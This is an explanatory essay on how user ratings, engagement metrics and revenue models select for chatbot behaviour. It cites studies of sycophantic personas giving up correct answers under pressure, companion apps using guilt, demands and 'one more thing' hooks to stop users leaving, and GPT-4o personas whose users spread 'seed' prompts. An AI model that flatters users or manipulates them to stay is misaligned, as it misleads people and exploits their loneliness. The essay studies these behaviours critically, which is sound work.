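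*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) is the most direct test of accuracy against approval. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without a persona and with each of three personas set in the system prompt. They instructed the "objective" persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, and the two sycophantic personas to be agreeable to different degrees. In one test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers.

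| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| No added persona | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used the four versions, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any other, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. But the strongly sycophantic version got no better ratings than the ordinary one.

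If ratings like these determined which version had successors, the objective one would lose. But selection might not push sycophancy much above its ordinary level, because users didn't rate extra sycophancy higher. They didn't rate it lower either, so the ratings wouldn't favor a model that kept its answers 60% of the time over one that kept them 9% of the time. However, each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences.

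The participants also had little chance to benefit from accuracy. The policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, had no agreed answer, and the final emails were about equally good no matter which version gave feedback. People might have preferred the objective version if the others had cost them money.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

A chatbot can also keep people talking without pleasing them. Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and some of their users say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, a language model simulated a user who chatted for four rounds and then said it was leaving.

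Five of the apps sometimes used guilt, pressure or a promise of something interesting to try to keep the user from leaving. They did so in 37% of cases on average, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, never did.

These replies count as manipulation if they change what people do in a way that helps the app persist and doesn't depend on people being better informed. They can be manipulative even if nobody planned them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites a definition of "dark patterns" in interface design as patterns that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Such a reply could begin as an accident of training and survive because it kept people in the app.

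De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows these results and how often each tactic appeared among the real apps' manipulative replies.

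| Reply to a goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time people stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a written action | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
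| Says it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

When people stayed after a manipulative reply, curiosity and anger explained some of the extra time and messages, and enjoyment explained none. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite to the software.

Selection favours different tactics depending on what the company measures. Every tactic keeps users in the chat longer after a goodbye than a neutral reply does, but describing the chatbot grabbing the user's arm makes users much more inclined to stop using the app. The hook of promising one more thing does best on both measures, so a company that watched its cancellations carefully would drop the threats and keep the hook. The hook is also a small case of mimicry, because it works by signalling that information is coming.

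The apps don't seem to have been selected only for these extra seconds. The two most common tactics in the real apps kept people for the least time, and the hook was fairly rare. The pleading may instead come from fiction and role-play in the models' training data, or from instructions to sound attached. Companies could probably keep people much longer after a goodbye if they began to optimise for it.

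### Personas that people pass on

In September 2025, the writer Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that seemed to spread from one user to another. Most of the cases involved GPT-4o. The chatbot took on a character that talked about spirals, awakening and its own consciousness, and its user began to publish material on its behalf. Some users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in another person's chatbot.

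If seeds work, they let a lineage reproduce without any decision by a developer. A model writes a seed, a user posts it on a forum, and a second user pastes it into another model, which writes more seeds.

Lopez called the personas parasitic. In February 2026, Raymond Douglas argued that the replicator is the underlying text pattern, not the persona. Similarly, when someone has a cold, the virus is what gets copied, and selection favours the cough it causes only if coughing spreads the virus. Selection favours a persona's pleas to be saved only if they make people copy the text that produces the persona. The pleas aren't evidence that the persona wants to survive.

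A parasite that multiplies faster usually makes its host sicker, but it may also infect others at a higher rate. Selection favours the parasites that cause the most new infections before the host recovers or dies. In 1950, the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. The virus at first killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but somewhat milder strains soon became the most common because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pass the virus on.

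How a parasite spreads also affects how harmful it becomes. A parasite that can pass only from parent to offspring depends on its host surviving and breeding, so selection tends to make it mild. One that spreads between unrelated hosts depends less on any one of them. In 1991, James Bull and colleagues tested this with two variants of a virus that infects bacteria. The milder variant outcompeted the more harmful one when the virus could pass only to an infected cell's descendants, and the reverse happened when the virus could also infect new cells.

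Suppose one text pattern produces a calm persona, and its user posts the pattern once a month for two years, for a total of 24 posts. Another pattern produces an intense persona, and its user posts that pattern ten times a month but burns out after three months and 30 posts. The intense persona has the advantage if patterns spread through public posts, but the calm one lasts eight times as long if they survive only in each user's saved memory.

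This suggests that patterns that spread through forums should do more harm than those that stay in private chats, and that banning seeds from a forum would favour milder patterns. Patterns that reach new models through training data might be the least restrained, because old posts stay online whatever happens to the people who wrote them. A commercial companion is more like a parasite that depends on its host, because its income depends on users staying well enough to keep paying, though they can be lonely and dependent for years and still do so.

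The evidence for any of this in chatbots is weak. Lopez gathered public posts, which overrepresent personas whose users like to post. Two people may also get similar characters because they use the same model, even if neither has seen a seed. The posts also don't show how often a seed works. Researchers could measure this by pasting seeds into new chats and comparing the results with those from other mystical text of the same length. The retirement of GPT-4o is another test, because patterns that replicate should sometimes take hold in other models, while a quirk of GPT-4o should fade with it.

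### Pressure against flattery

Companies also select against sycophancy. After April 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would therefore give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

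Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. A laboratory at MIT found that it did significantly better in simulated crises. Both found that it still had weaknesses, such as missing harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Lawsuits can make harm to a few people expensive for a company even when most users are content and usage figures barely change. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, and the *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. OpenAI's own analysis found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people. If they all stopped using ChatGPT, its user numbers would fall by less than 0.1%, and an A/B test would probably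 miss the change.

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT and reports that some users stopped trusting the chatbot's praise because it praised everything. Complaints about trust appeared in only about 1.3% of the discussions, and other users said that validation had helped them. In the choice between three chatbots, 45% of people passed over the sycophantic one, and those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

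But pressure for warmth continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The test by Naveed and Fain also shows that the problem is far from solved. GPT-5.4-mini, with no added persona, agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark and gave up many correct answers under pressure. It is a small model, so larger ones may do better.

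### What the revenue model rewards

An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are some evidence of usefulness, since people abandon useless products, but heavy use is a poor sign of benefit. When OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may simply use it more. How much a company gains from heavy use depends on how it makes money.

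Suppose the sound adviser settles a customer's question in one five-minute chat a week, while the pleasant adviser has four 20-minute chats with the customer each week. The customer then spends about 20 minutes a month with the sound adviser, or 320 with the pleasant one. If either adviser costs one cent a minute to run and advertisers pay two cents a minute, the sound adviser makes a monthly profit of 20 cents and the pleasant one makes $3.20. The pleasant adviser is 16 times as profitable, even if the customer learns nothing. Relying on advertising could also reward advice that favours the advertisers.

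A flat subscription reverses this. At $20 a month, the sound adviser makes $19.80 per customer and the pleasant one $16.80, because extra conversation adds computing costs but no revenue. But a small difference in loyalty can outweigh the saving. If 5% of the sound adviser's customers cancel each month, each brings in $396 on average before leaving. The pleasant adviser makes more per customer if its monthly cancellation rate is below about 4.2%. Subscriptions therefore favour short, useful answers only if customers who get them are almost as loyal as those who get company.

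Some subscriptions also charge for more conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist being left, describes limits on dialogue as one way platforms are beginning to make money from attachment. When a companion pleads with its user as the free messages run out, the plea also promotes the next subscription tier. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, Flourish was the only app without paid extras and the only one that never manipulated users when they said goodbye. This fits the idea that revenue matters, but six apps are too few to establish it. Of the three apps with advertisements, two were the most manipulative, while the third, Chai, was the least manipulative of the five that manipulated users.

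Payment by result rewards an adviser according to what happens to the customer, as a rater who saw the outcome would. If the adviser gets 10% of whatever its customers gain, advice that earns a customer $400 brings in $40, and pleasant conversation alone brings in nothing.

Charging a fee only on gains also creates new ways for advisers to earn money without helping customers. Suppose another adviser recommends a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $1,000. Before the fee, its customers break even on average. The adviser collects $100 from each winner and does not compensate the losers, so it earns an average of $50 per customer and outcompetes the sound adviser. To prevent this, advisers would have to share customers' losses as well as their gains.

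Both sides also have to be able to measure the result. Some companies charge for customer-service chatbots by the resolved conversation. If a conversation counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the company earns the same amount whether the chatbot answered the question or the customer gave up.
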